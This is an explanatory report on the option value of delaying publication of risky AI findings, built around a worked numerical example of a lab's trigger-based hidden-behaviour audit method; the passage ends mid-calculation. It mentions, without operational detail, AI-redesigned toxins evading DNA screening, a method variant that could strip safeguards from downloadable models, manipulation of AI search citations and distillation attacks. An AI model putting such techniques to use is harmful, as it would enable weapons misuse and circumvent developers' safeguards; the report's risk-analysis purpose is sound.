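# The option value of delaying publication of risky AI findings

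## What is the argument for waiting before publishing a risky AI finding?

AI researchers who discover something that could do harm in the wrong hands can usually publish it later if they wait, but they cannot take it back once it is published. Waiting therefore has what economists call option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open. Option value matters most when one course of action is final and the other is not. For example, a valley flooded for a reservoir is lost, but a valley left alone can still be flooded next year.

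The argument for delay builds on this asymmetry. When researchers are unsure whether publishing would do more harm than good, and expect to know more before long, they should count the option value of waiting before they decide. This value is how much better off the holder of a finding is by deciding later, with more information, than by publishing now. A finding here is any result, method or discovered weakness that its holder could publish, whether it comes from research on AI or from an AI system itself. Nearly all the hard cases are dual-use, meaning the finding would help both people who want to do harm and people who would prevent it or do other good.

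### Findings that raise the question

Some findings are methods of misuse. In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, asked whether freely available AI tools could redesign known toxins so that safety software would no longer recognise them. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, he and the protein engineer Bruce Wittmann generated thousands of variants of the poison ricin on a computer, rewriting each protein's sequence while preserving its structure and active sites. Companies that make DNA to order screen each order for dangerous sequences, but the rewritten sequences passed through the existing filters.

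Other findings are weaknesses that AI models find in systems everyone relies on. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

The argument for waiting applies less obviously to insights into how to train AI models, because these mainly speed up rivals. Google DeepMind now holds back papers that it considers strategic for six months, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, which draws on reporting by the Financial Times. One researcher there could not imagine the company now releasing its 2017 paper on the Transformer, the design on which the GPT models rest. OpenAI, by contrast, recently published measurements of its own training progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*,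 its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), granted that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but judged that the need for shared safety measures mattered more. A lab's loss of its lead counts as a harm for this argument only if faster competition makes other people less safe. A company that says it is withholding a training insight for safety's sake may have trouble showing that it is not just protecting its lead.

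### What publishing and withholding involve

Researchers who withhold a risky finding usually still tell some people. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the cryptographic weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to them, and then told the public that they exist without revealing the methods. Horvitz's group spent ten months working confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others on better screening software, and published in the journal *Science* in October 2025, after the improvements were in wide use. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, researchers who want the more hazardous data and code must still apply to a biosecurity nonprofit, which checks their identity and intentions, and there is a provision for declassifying the material when the risk subsides. When deciding whom to tell during the work, the group reasoned that anyone with the tools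 and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to be told.

Publication can be partial too. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measures how people can plant material on public websites so that AI search engines will cite it. The researchers published the measurements but withheld the templates and tools that would have made the manipulation easy to copy. They argued that firms already sell this kind of manipulation and that defenders need the numbers more than manipulators do. The release of a whole AI model can also be partial. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares access controlled by the developer, a defender-first window (in which selected defenders have the model before the public does), and open release with and without default safeguards, in which anyone can download the model's parameters.

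The holder of a risky AI finding can usually decide separately whether to publish that a weakness exists, how serious it is, and how to exploit it. The argument for waiting applies to whichever of these the holder can still withhold.

### The argument step by step

Suppose a lab has invented a cheap method for finding hidden behaviours in AI models, which appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Auditors everywhere could use it immediately. The lab's researchers think the method is probably harmless, but one of them has noticed that a variant might remove the safeguards that stop downloadable models from helping to build weapons. Nobody could repair the copies that people already have. The lab can settle the question by privately testing the variant on a wide range of models, which will take two months. Based on what the lab knows today, the likely benefit of publishing outweighs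 the small chance of harm, so publishing looks like the right decision.

The case for waiting anyway runs as follows.

1. Nobody can take back a publication.
2. The holder of a finding can stop withholding it at any time.
3. The holder is unsure whether publishing would do net harm, that is, more harm than good.
4. Time will reduce that uncertainty.
5. Therefore it can be right to wait, even when publishing now looks good on balance.

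If the lab publishes its audit method today, the world gets the benefit if the method is harmless and the damage if it is not. If the lab waits two months for the test, it can still publish a harmless method and can withhold a harmful one. Waiting therefore gives up two months of a probable benefit to avoid an improbable harm. This can be the right choice, depending on the sizes and probabilities of the benefit and the harm, which a short formula can combine.

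Premise 4 implicitly requires that the new information could change the decision. If the lab would publish whatever the test showed, the test could not improve that decision, and the two-month delay would be a pure loss.

### Where the argument came from

The argument comes from economists' work on parks and dams. In 1964 Burton Weisbrod pointed out that people may pay to preserve a park they might never visit, because they value being able to go. Ten years later Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied the kind of decision that publication involves, in which a step is irreversible, its outcome is uncertain, and the decision-maker can learn more by waiting. Economists call the gain from that learning, if one does wait, quasi-option value. In its treatment of cost-benefit analysis, the OECD says that analysts can adapt the usual decision rule to uncertainty combined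 with irreversibility, as long as there is also an opportunity to gather new information.

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information that may cause harm, or enable someone to cause it, spreads or might spread. He separated data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where a general idea is enough for a capable person to start work, and attention hazards, where the danger comes from drawing attention to something already known. A lab that publishes only part of a finding, announcing a weakness but keeping the method secret, has dealt with the data hazard. An idea hazard may remain, because news that something is possible may encourage others to look for it.

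Bostrom set out to catalogue the harms of information. He expressly left open how they compare with its benefits, and he did not argue for delay. In an earlier draft, Bostrom (2009) remarked that often "the best response is no response" and warned that policies restricting information have tended to serve special interests.

The argument for delaying decisions that are hard to reverse came from an essay on an unrelated subject. In *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, Schubert and Garfinkel (2017) advised effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good, on whether it should grow large, become openly political or relax its standards of honesty. They compared such steps to dyeing a white cloth black, which one can do on any day but can hardly undo. They considered a decision less reversible the higher the direct cost of going back. They argued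 that the movement can have a strong reason to put off a hard-to-reverse step if it expects to become less uncertain about it, and that the harder the step is to reverse, the more the movement should spend on research and small trials beforehand.

Their essay also describes limits to this reasoning. Reversibility has no value to someone who already knows how good each option is, or to someone who is deeply uncertain but has no way of learning more. An irreversible option may also be the right choice if it is good enough on average.

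In *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, Michael Aird (posting as MichaelA, 2023) recommended Schubert and Garfinkel's essay as a good explanation of the argument. He listed public discussion that might involve information hazards among the decisions people apply it to, and thought the argument was often sound but usually stated too simply. He noted that actions can be more or less reversible, and that the ability to act later is also a matter of degree, since delay reduces the benefits and can miss the opportunity altogether.

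He added that delay can be better than acting now only if the holder expects to decide with better information or expects the action itself to become more beneficial. The real cases above rely heavily on the second reason. Horvitz's group already knew that the redesigned toxins got past the filters, and it waited mainly so that companies could fix the filters. Anthropic and OpenAI want defenders to have time to move to newer cryptographic standards. In both cases, there would have been reason to delay even with nothing left to learn. The lab with the audit method differs because its two-month delay will not make the world safer. The lab will only learn what it has found, so its case for waiting depends entirely on the value of that knowledge.

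### What the objections attack

Critics of delay usually accept the argument's logic. Some deny that one of its four premises holds in the case at hand, while others accept all four but say that the drawbacks of waiting are too great.

| Objection | What it attacks | In the case of the audit method |
|---|---|---|
| The effects of publication fade, or defenders can repair them | Premise 1: nobody can take back a publication | Developers replace the vulnerable models within weeks |
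| Someone else will soon publish the same thing | Premises 1 and 2: publishing changes little for long, and the holder does not control when withholding ends | A rival lab posts the variant before the test is over |
| The finding may leak | Premise 2: the holder can choose when to stop withholding | An employee passes the variant to a friend |
| The right moment will pass | Premise 2: the holder can publish just as well later | A regulator settles its audit rules without knowing of the method |
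| No plausible result would change the decision | Premise 3: the holder is really in doubt | The lab would publish whatever the test showed |
| Only release shows what people will do with a finding | Premise 4: waiting brings knowledge | The private test misses the uses that attackers think of |
| Safety work stalls, or the lab loses trust | The conclusion: the gain from waiting exceeds its cost | Hidden behaviours go unnoticed for two more months |

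The prospect of rediscovery weakens the argument for waiting the most, because it undermines two premises at once. Commey argues that withholding a dual-use model delays only those who have no other route to a similar capability, and that if well-funded attackers have such routes while ordinary defenders do not, the delay can fall mostly on the defenders. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which are withholding their methods, cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

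Premise 1, that publication can't be undone, has firmer support, at least where a finding gives many people a new ability to do harm. According to *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, a single well-meaning scientist can irretrievably release such a finding.

Secrecy can also hinder the learning that is supposed to justify it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes a case from 2013, when researchers reported finding a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence because no remedy existed. This kept the sequence from would-be poisoners, but it also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories obtained strains of the bacterium, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins.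 Withholding the sequence had made it harder for anyone to discover how large the danger was.

### A delay with a purpose

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis of the audit method would use the lab's present estimates to compare publishing now with never publishing, and would favor publishing. The option argument adds an alternative that this comparison omits, which is to decide in two months, and requires publishing now to be better than that too. It is still a cost-benefit analysis, and it neither gives harms extra weight nor assumes that the lab is risk-averse.

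Under a blanket precautionary rule, researchers would withhold anything that might do serious harm. The lab would have to withhold the audit method for as long as any real chance of harm remained, even if no one was investigating the risk. Lewis and colleagues make a more careful case for caution. They hold that uncertainty about the degree of a hazard is usually a reason for care, because underestimating a danger tends to do more harm than overestimating it. It follows, they argue, that information clarifying the hazard is very valuable. The option argument depends on this last point, so it gives no reason to wait when no such information is coming, however frightening the finding.

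For the same reason, the option argument cannot justify permanent secrecy. A lab that relies on it should be able to say what it expects to learn, by when, and which result would lead it to publish. Google DeepMind's six-month embargo has an end date, but it is reportedly meant to protect a commercial lead, so the option argument does not support it. In the invented case, the lab has its answer after two months and no longer has this reason to wait. If the variant turns out harmless, the lab should publish. If it strips out safeguards, the lab may have good grounds to keep withholding it, perhaps for years, but because of the harm the test revealed rather than the value of keeping the choice open.

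## How is the value of waiting calculated?

Putting numbers on the invented lab's audit method shows how to calculate the option value of waiting.

Suppose the lab's researchers estimate a 20% chance that publishing would do net harm (p = 0.2). One benefit-month is the good that a month of public access does if the method is harmless (b = 1). If the method is harmful, each month of public access does net harm worth three benefit-months (h = 3). The private test takes two months (the learning time, τ = 2) and is always accurate. After twelve months (T = 12), newer methods replace this one, and both the good and the harm stop. Assume for now that no rival is about to publish the same method.

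### The audit method in numbers

If the lab publishes today, the world gets twelve months of benefit with probability 0.8 and twelve months of harm with probability 0.2:

0.8 × 12 − 0.2 × 36 = 2.4

The result is positive, so a lab that could only publish now or never would publish. If the lab tests first, it gives up two months. With probability 0.8 the test clears the method and the public has it for the remaining ten months. With probability 0.2 the test reveals the harm, the lab keeps the method private, and the world neither gains nor loses:

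0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.0

Waiting therefore gains 8.0 − 2.4 = 5.6 benefit-months. In symbols, as long as publishing now beats never publishing, the gain is

phT − (1 − p)bτ

The first term is the expected harm the test prevents, here 7.2. The second is the expected benefit the public loses during the test, here 1.6.

All of this gain comes from the test. If the lab waited two months and then published the method untested, the expected value would be 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.0, less than the 2.4 from publishing today.

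### Forests and ring roads

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how much of a natural area to develop now and how much to leave for a later decision. Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners usually replace each uncertain quantity with its average and pick the option with the best total. Henry proved that this method leads them to take irreversible steps too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

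The mistake lies in the order of two operations. A planner who averages first and then chooses has assumed that the later choice will be made in ignorance. A planner who expects to learn should instead find the best choice in each possible case and average afterwards. If X is the value of publishing at the end of the test period and withholding is worth zero, the two calculations are

max(E[X], 0) and E[max(X, 0)]

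where E stands for the average over the possible cases. In the lab's case X is 10 if the method is harmless and −30 if it is harmful. Averaging first gives 2.0, and the lab publishes. Choosing first gives 10 in the harmless case and 0 in the harmful one, for an average of 8.0. The difference of 6.0 is the quasi-option value. It can never be negative, because a lab that learns something can always ignore it.

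A rational person who expects more information before a later choice will take a less irreversible position today. Henry called this the irreversibility effect. Rauchs and Willinger (1996) tested it in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* by varying the information that subjects could expect, and the subjects' choices strongly supported Henry's result.

### The option to invest

Economists studying business investment reached a similar result using the theory of financial options. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a set price, and the owner gives up that right by using it. A firm that can build a factory now or later has a similar choice. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, whose 1994 book popularized this approach, argued that a firm that invests irreversibly gives up the chance to wait for news. They called the lost option value "an opportunity cost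 that must be included as part of the cost", in a passage that the OECD's *Quasi-option value* quotes.

Their measure compares the best the holder can do when waiting is possible with the best it can do when the choice is now or never:

max(publish now, test first) − max(publish now, never publish)

For the lab this is max(2.4, 8.0) − max(2.4, 0) = 5.6, the gain from waiting found above.

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1986, calculated how far benefits must exceed costs before an irreversible step makes sense. Their opening example was a canal through the Everglades. In their model the estimated benefit V of a project drifts at an average rate α and also fluctuates at random, with variance σ² a year, while the cost F stays fixed. The investor should wait until V reaches a threshold V*:

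V* = F × ε / (ε − 1)

Here ε is the positive solution of ½σ²ε(ε − 1) + αε = ρ, and ρ is the interest rate. With a variance of 0.02, an interest rate of 2% and no drift, ε is 2, so the investor should wait until benefits are twice the cost. A project whose benefits only equal its cost today has no value under ordinary analysis. Here it is worth 25 cents for every dollar of cost, only because the investor may build it later.

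The value of waiting depends heavily on how the benefits change during the delay. McDonald and Siegel found that the 25 cents shrink to 6.3 if the benefits decline by 5% a year. By the same formula, the threshold drops from 2 times the cost to about 1.2 times. A finding about current AI models may lose its usefulness much faster than 5% a year. In their model, the chance that the opportunity suddenly becomes worthless, for instance because a rival acts first, has the same effect as a higher interest rate.

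Their investor receives news gradually, whereas the lab expects one decisive answer on a known date, so the lab's threshold is different and simpler. With a perfect test, publishing at once is right only if the expected benefit is at least T/τ times the expected harm, where T is the horizon and τ is the length of the test. For a twelve-month horizon and a two-month test, that ratio is six. The audit method's expected benefit of 9.6 is only 1.3 times its expected harm of 7.2, which is below the threshold.

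### Separating learning from delay

For the lab, the land economists' measure, the quasi-option value, is 6.0, and the investment economists' measure, the Dixit–Pindyck value, is 5.6. Economists disagreed for some years about whether the two measures were the same. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) explains how they are related. The quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that the lab waits. The Dixit–Pindyck value is the net value of waiting, given that the lab learns, so it also includes what the lab loses by delaying.

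| Measure | What it compares | Value for the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Net present value | Publishing now with never publishing | 2.4 |
| Simple option value | Publishing untested after two months with never publishing | 2.0 |
| Quasi-option value | Deciding after two months with the test result and without it | 6.0 |
| Pure postponement value | Publishing untested after two months with publishing now | −0.4 |
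| Dixit–Pindyck option value | Testing first with the better of publishing now and never publishing | 5.6 |

The 5.6 is thus a gain of 6.0 from learning minus a loss of 0.4 from postponement. Traeger took the term "pure postponement value" from the economists Mensink and Requate, who noted that it can be negative and is therefore not really an option value. This report continues to use "option value of waiting" for the Dixit–Pindyck measure.

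Writers define quasi-option value differently. The OECD defines it as the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better of the two immediate choices, so an analyst using that definition would report 5.6 where Traeger would report 6.0. Both would advise the lab to wait.

Traeger showed that a planner should act now only if doing so is worth more than the simple option value and the quasi-option value added together. For the lab, publishing now is worth 2.4 and the two option values total 8.0, so it should wait. Comparing net present value with quasi-option value alone can give the wrong answer. If the chance of harm were 10%, publishing now would be worth 7.2 and the quasi-option value would be only 3.0, which would seem to favor publishing. But that comparison omits the simple option value of 6.0, which reflects the lab's ability to publish after the test. The two option values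 total 9.0, which is more than 7.2, so the lab should still wait.

In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing with equal chances, for an average profit of 1. A planner who will learn the outcome next period should wait unless next period's payoffs are worth less than two-thirds of today's. In the lab's case, the shrinking horizon takes the place of this discount. The two-month test leaves ten-twelfths of the original value, and the lab would break even with a test lasting nine months.

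### Why only bad news counts

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Ben Bernanke (1980) used the same reasoning to explain why business investment rises and falls so sharply. He imagined an economy that imports energy just after its suppliers have formed a cartel. Firms can build machines that use a lot of energy or machines that save it, but they do not know how long the cartel will last. Investment can collapse while they wait to find out, even though building either kind of machine looks better than building nothing.

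Bernanke's rule is to make an irreversible investment only if

cost of delay > probability that investing now proves a mistake × average size of the mistake

If the lab delays publication by two months, it forgoes an expected 0.4 benefit-months, because publication does an expected 0.2 benefit-months of net good each month. There is a 0.2 chance that publishing now would prove a mistake, which would do 30 benefit-months of harm over the ten months after the delay. Waiting therefore avoids an expected 0.2 × 30 = 6.0 benefit-months of harm. This is much more than 0.4, so the lab should wait. In Traeger's terms, 0.4 is the postponement loss and 6.0 is the quasi-option value.

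Good news does not appear on the right-hand side of the rule because, if the test clears the method, the lab publishes, as it would have done anyway. Economists call this the bad news principle. Maoz, an economist at the University of Haifa, explains that for a given current return, the willingness to invest now depends only on how severe the possible bad news is.

A larger benefit weakens the case for waiting only by raising the current return, which is what each month of delay gives up. Suppose the harm were 4 a month instead of 3 and the benefit 1.25 instead of 1. Publishing now would still be worth 2.4, but the gain from waiting would rise from 5.6 to 7.6 because the possible mistake would be larger. If the harm instead stayed at 3 and the benefit doubled to 2, the possible mistake would be the same size as in the original case, but two months of delay would give up 2.0 instead of 0.4,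 so the gain from waiting would fall to 4.0.

A high expected value is therefore a poor reason to hurry. Bernanke pointed out that it can be right to make an investment with a small positive value while deferring one whose value is arbitrarily large. If every benefit and harm in the lab's example were a hundred times greater, publishing now would be worth 240, but the lab should still wait. A trivial finding that could not hurt anyone should be published immediately. Bernanke's result does not depend on a dislike of risk, and he noted that it holds even for people who enjoy gambling. List and Haigh tested the options model on students and professional traders in *Investment under Uncertainty* and found that their behavior was broadly in line with it.

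Bernanke also considered investments that people can make partially. An investor should keep adding to such an investment until the cost of waiting equals the expected regret over the last unit. For a finding, this suggests that the holder should immediately publish the parts they are unlikely to regret releasing, and delay the rest. For example, the lab might announce which models contain hidden behaviors but withhold the search code until the test is over. This suggestion calls for some caution because Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some standard results need changing when a decision-maker can choose any level of development instead of all or nothing.

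### When the value disappears

The lab gains nothing by waiting if any one of three conditions fails.

**Irreversibility.** If the lab could recall every copy of the method and stop all further harm, it would publish today, run the test anyway, and withdraw the method if the test went badly. The expected value would be 0.8 × 12 − 0.2 × 6 = 8.4, compared with 8.0 for testing first. McDonald and Siegel similarly observed that waiting has no value for an investor who can always recover the cost.

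Waiting for a test has value only if the researchers are uncertain whether the method is harmful. If they knew it was harmless, publishing now would be worth 12, and waiting two months would reduce that value by 2. If they knew it was harmful, they would never publish, so a test would add no value.

**Information that could change the decision.** Without a test to provide such information, waiting is worth 2.0 and publishing now is worth 2.4. Bernanke similarly remarked that uncertainty does not affect the decision to invest if it will not shrink soon.

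### How the answer moves

The lab's 20% estimate is a judgment that its own researchers might dispute. The table varies the chance of harm and keeps everything else in the example fixed.

| Chance of harm | Publish now | Test first | Option value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.5 | 9.9 | 0 |
| 5% | 9.6 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 10% | 7.2 | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 2.4 | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| 25% | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
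| 50% | −12.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 90% | −31.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Below about 5.3%, the harm that the test might prevent is too unlikely to justify a two-month delay, and the lab should publish at once. The option value is greatest at 25%, where publishing now and never publishing are equally good. Above 25%, a lab that had to decide today would never publish, so the test is useful because it may show that the method is harmless and secrecy is unnecessary.

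Real tests make mistakes. Let r be the probability that the test gives the right verdict, whether the method is harmless or harmful. If the lab acts on the verdict, testing first is worth 14r − 6. If the test is right 90% of the time, testing first is worth 6.6, so waiting still gains 4.2. At 80% the gain is 2.8, and at 60% it is zero.

A still weaker test would not change what the lab does. If a test that is right 55% of the time raised an alarm, the chance of harm would rise from 20% to about 23%. That is below the 25% at which the lab would stop wanting to publish, so the lab would publish whether or not the test raised an alarm. By contrast, an alarm from a test that is right 90% of the time would raise the chance of harm to 69%.

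Each percentage point added to the rate of false alarms reduces the value of waiting by 0.08 benefit-months, and each point added to the rate of missed dangers reduces it by 0.06. A missed danger does three times as much damage per month as a false alarm, but the method is four times as likely to be harmless as harmful, so there are more chances for a false alarm. The calculation assumes that the lab never publishes after an alarm. If the lab could run a second test, false alarms would do less damage.

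Few people have measured option value in real decisions, so it is hard to say how much it matters. The OECD describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, which found that option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than settling ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. By contrast, in a small survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the value respondents placed on being able to learn for another year was more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. The OECD considers the size of the figure less important than whether thinking about delay changes the decision. For the lab, that means checking whether its estimate of harm is nearer to 2% or 20% before trying to make it more precise.

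### AI firms and the timing of releases

In *Real Option AI*, Buhai (2025) applies option theory to when AI firms release products. In his model, a firm privately observes the state of its technology and reputation, and the public learns about that state only from the noisy results the firm publishes. The firm can make a patch, which is a cheap, easily reversed improvement, or a pivot, which is an expensive change that is harder to reverse, such as a new base model. It acts when its private state crosses one of two thresholds. Customers adopt the product once their opinion of it is high enough.

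The firm also controls how often it publishes results. Buhai shows that, if this control is cheap, the firm does best to announce short periods of silence around its thresholds. No new result can then suddenly shift public opinion, and the firm chooses between acting and waiting without wavering. This would explain why AI companies go quiet, issue a run of small updates, go quiet again and then launch something large. The model predicts that a firm will publish fewer performance and safety results just before a major release. Buhai explains how to test this prediction but leaves the data work for later. He suggests that regulators allow short quiet periods that firms announce in advance, with a cap on their total length, and warns that simultaneous silence across the industry would do harm.

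The firm in Buhai's model keeps quiet to manage what others believe about it, while the lab keeps its method private to find out whether the method is dangerous. Buhai measures welfare as the benefit to customers plus the value of the firm. This excludes harm to third parties, such as the victims of a weapon that someone built with the firm's help, and those people matter most to the lab's decision. He also leaves competition between several firms to future work.

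Leaving out harm to third parties can reverse the decision. A lab that counted the benefits of its audit method but not this harm would set h at zero. It would then value publishing now at 9.6 and testing first at 8.0, so it would publish now.

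## Is publishing really irreversible, and is withholding really reversible?

The case for testing the audit method first assumes that a harmful method, once published, does harm for all twelve months whatever the lab does next. It also assumes that the lab loses only two months of benefit by waiting. Real findings rarely fit either assumption exactly, and the difference can be large enough to change the decision.

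### Withdrawing what is already public

How fully a holder can withdraw a finding depends on the form it was released in. In the table below, model weights are the numerical parameters that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Hosted access means users send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers.

| What the holder releases | Can the holder withdraw it? | What may still limit the harm |
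|---|---|---|
| A described idea | No, since there is no copy to delete | People lose interest before anyone acts on it |
| A full method | No, since readers keep copies and can repeat the steps | Defenders repair the weakness |
| Code | Partly: websites delete copies, but others repost or rewrite them | Defenders repair the weakness, and casual users give up looking |
| Downloadable model weights | Partly: websites delete copies, but private copies keep working | The largest models need expensive hardware |
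| Hosted access to a model | Yes, except for what users have already obtained | The host adds safeguards |

A developer who hosts a model can monitor its use, revoke access, update its safeguards or discontinue it. The developer loses all these powers over any downloaded copy, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out. A host can act quickly. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to disable two new models three days after their launch, according to *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026). Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026).

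Even a company that hosts its own model cannot take back what users have already obtained. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three rival labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, so they could train their own models on the answers. Closing the accounts would stop further copying, but the rivals would keep the answers they already had.

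Weights are much harder to withdraw. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls releasing them "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Deleting copies from the main websites is still a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), though not to motivated ones, who can find the model elsewhere. Tse and colleagues also say that running and modifying the largest open models takes so much computing power and expertise that the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. But once one of these actors has removed a model's safeguards, they can pass the altered version to many others.

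Code is hard to recall once it is public. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included a file in a routine update that led to the full source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Within hours, people had copied the roughly 500,000 lines across the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Anthropic's copyright notices removed about 8,100 repositories, but TechDefused reports that the company then retracted most of the notices because they had reached further than it intended, leaving only those against one repository and 96 copies of it. By then, one programmer had used AI tools to rewrite the code in other programming languages, which kept it available, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*. If AI tools can also quickly turn a written method into working code,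 a lab that publishes its method but keeps its code private withholds less than it used to.

Deleting copies can't take back an idea, but the idea's effects may fade. MichaelA argued that an action is reversible to the extent that its effects die away by themselves or that someone can actively undo them. In his example, campaigners bring an issue to politicians' attention and later regret it. Other concerns may then push the issue aside, or the politicians might have taken it up later anyway, in which case the campaign only brought their interest forward. He expected this kind of fading to matter more than deliberate reversal, which would mean going back to the people the campaigners had persuaded and explaining the change of mind. Deliberate reversal is harder still for someone who regrets publicizing a dangerous idea, because asking people to forget it draws attention to it again. Fading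 interest is less reassuring when a full method has been published, since one determined reader with a saved copy could still use it.

### Repairing the damage instead

Someone who publishes a finding cannot take it back, but may still be able to make it harmless. If Horvitz's group had published at once, DNA companies could still have updated their screening software, but would-be poisoners could have used the finding until the companies finished.

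Repairs work best when defenders control the vulnerable system. The feared variant of the audit method would instead strip the safeguards from models that people have already downloaded. Bengio and colleagues note that the host of a closed model can give every user a fix at once, whereas the developer of an open one cannot guarantee that users will adopt it. Attackers have good reason not to adopt it. Some repairs also come too late to prevent all the damage. If a published weakness lets attackers break an encryption method, switching to a new method protects future messages but not those already recorded by attackers.

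The lab can calculate how irreversible publication has to be before waiting is worthwhile. Let s be the share of the expected harm that remains after every attempt at repair. Publishing now is then worth

9.6 − 7.2s

and testing first is still worth 8.0. Waiting is better if s is greater than 1.6 / 7.2, or about 22%. If repairs would prevent half the harm, waiting gains 2.0 benefit-months instead of 5.6. If developers could end all the harm within about 2.7 months of publication, the lab would gain nothing by testing first. Publication therefore does not have to be completely irreversible for the argument to work, but a quick and thorough repair defeats it.

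### What waiting uses up

Someone who keeps a finding private can normally still release it later. In September 2026, Google restricted access to its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, and said it was withholding the model from the public for now (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Google can still release the model next year, but the public will have gone without it until then.

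Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, pointed out that every loss is irreversible in this sense, because time runs only one way. If a company starts drilling for oil in Alaska five years late, nobody can go back and use the oil during those five years. He suggested that irreversibility may be a continuum, and that the useful question is how much it would cost to restore the earlier state.

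Delaying publication can also make it less useful. A warning about a model, for example, is most useful before hospitals and banks have built the model into their systems. MichaelA thought that people who wait usually end up better informed, but that the action they put off usually becomes less beneficial in the meantime.

The option to publish later is also worth nothing if the lab never uses it. The lab's figure of 8.0 for testing first assumes that it will certainly publish a method that passes the test. But the researcher responsible may leave, or the company may lose interest. If the chance of publishing after a good result is only 75%, testing first is worth 6.0. At 30%, it is worth 2.4, the same as publishing today.

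The holder of an unpublished finding may not remain free to decide whether to publish it. In June 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI restricted a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the government had approved. O'Brien reports that OpenAI called the restriction temporary and objected to it becoming the long-term default. A government that learns of an unpublished finding might make a similar request. The holder also loses control if the finding leaks or if someone else publishes it first.

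### When both choices are irreversible

Economists have studied this problem in pollution policy. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) considered a government that can pay to stop emissions of a pollutant. Because the government cannot recover the money, it has a reason to wait for better information about the damage. But the pollutant accumulates during the wait and may take many years to disperse, which is a reason to act early. Pindyck called the damage that early action avoids a "sunk benefit".

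In his main example, stopping the emissions costs $2 billion, and each ton of the pollutant in the environment does $20 of damage a year. The damage per ton changes unpredictably over time. His formula implies that a government that ignored this uncertainty would act once the damage exceeded $16 a ton, so it would act today. A government that allows for it should wait until the damage reaches $32. The government should act sooner if the pollutant disperses more slowly. If 1% of it dispersed each year instead of 2%, the $32 threshold would fall to about $27.

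Harm from withholding a safety finding can build up in the same way. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications depend on a few open models, flaws in those models spread to all the applications, and the original developer cannot make anyone install a fix. If the audit method would have exposed such a flaw, each month of testing lets more developers build on the flawed model, and publishing later will not undo their work.

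*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) analyzes the tension between two kinds of irreversibility in pollution control. A society that expects to learn more may want to pollute less now in case the damage is permanent, but it may also want to spend less on pollution control in case the equipment turns out to be a waste. In Pindyck's account, faster learning favors lower emissions now if society can recover what it spends on control. If it cannot recover all of the money, uncertainty can favor either higher or lower emissions. A lab that expects to learn more therefore cannot conclude that it should wait just because publication is irreversible. It also has to know how much of the loss from withholding is permanent.

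Sunstein made the same objection to precautionary rules that single out irreversible harm. Cutting fossil fuel use may increase dependence on nuclear power, which carries irreversible risks of its own. He concluded that the decision depends on how likely and how large the losses are on every side. He still judged that the permanent losses from climate change justify large investments that can't be recovered. He also observed that irreversibility alone doesn't call for special precautions, since losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible too.

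A deadline can reverse the lab's decision. Suppose that a regulator will settle its rules for auditing AI models next month and will not reopen them for years. If the audit method is public by then and is harmless, the rules will require developers to use it, which adds 10 benefit-months to its value. Publishing now is then worth

0.8 × (12 + 10) − 0.2 × 36 = 10.4

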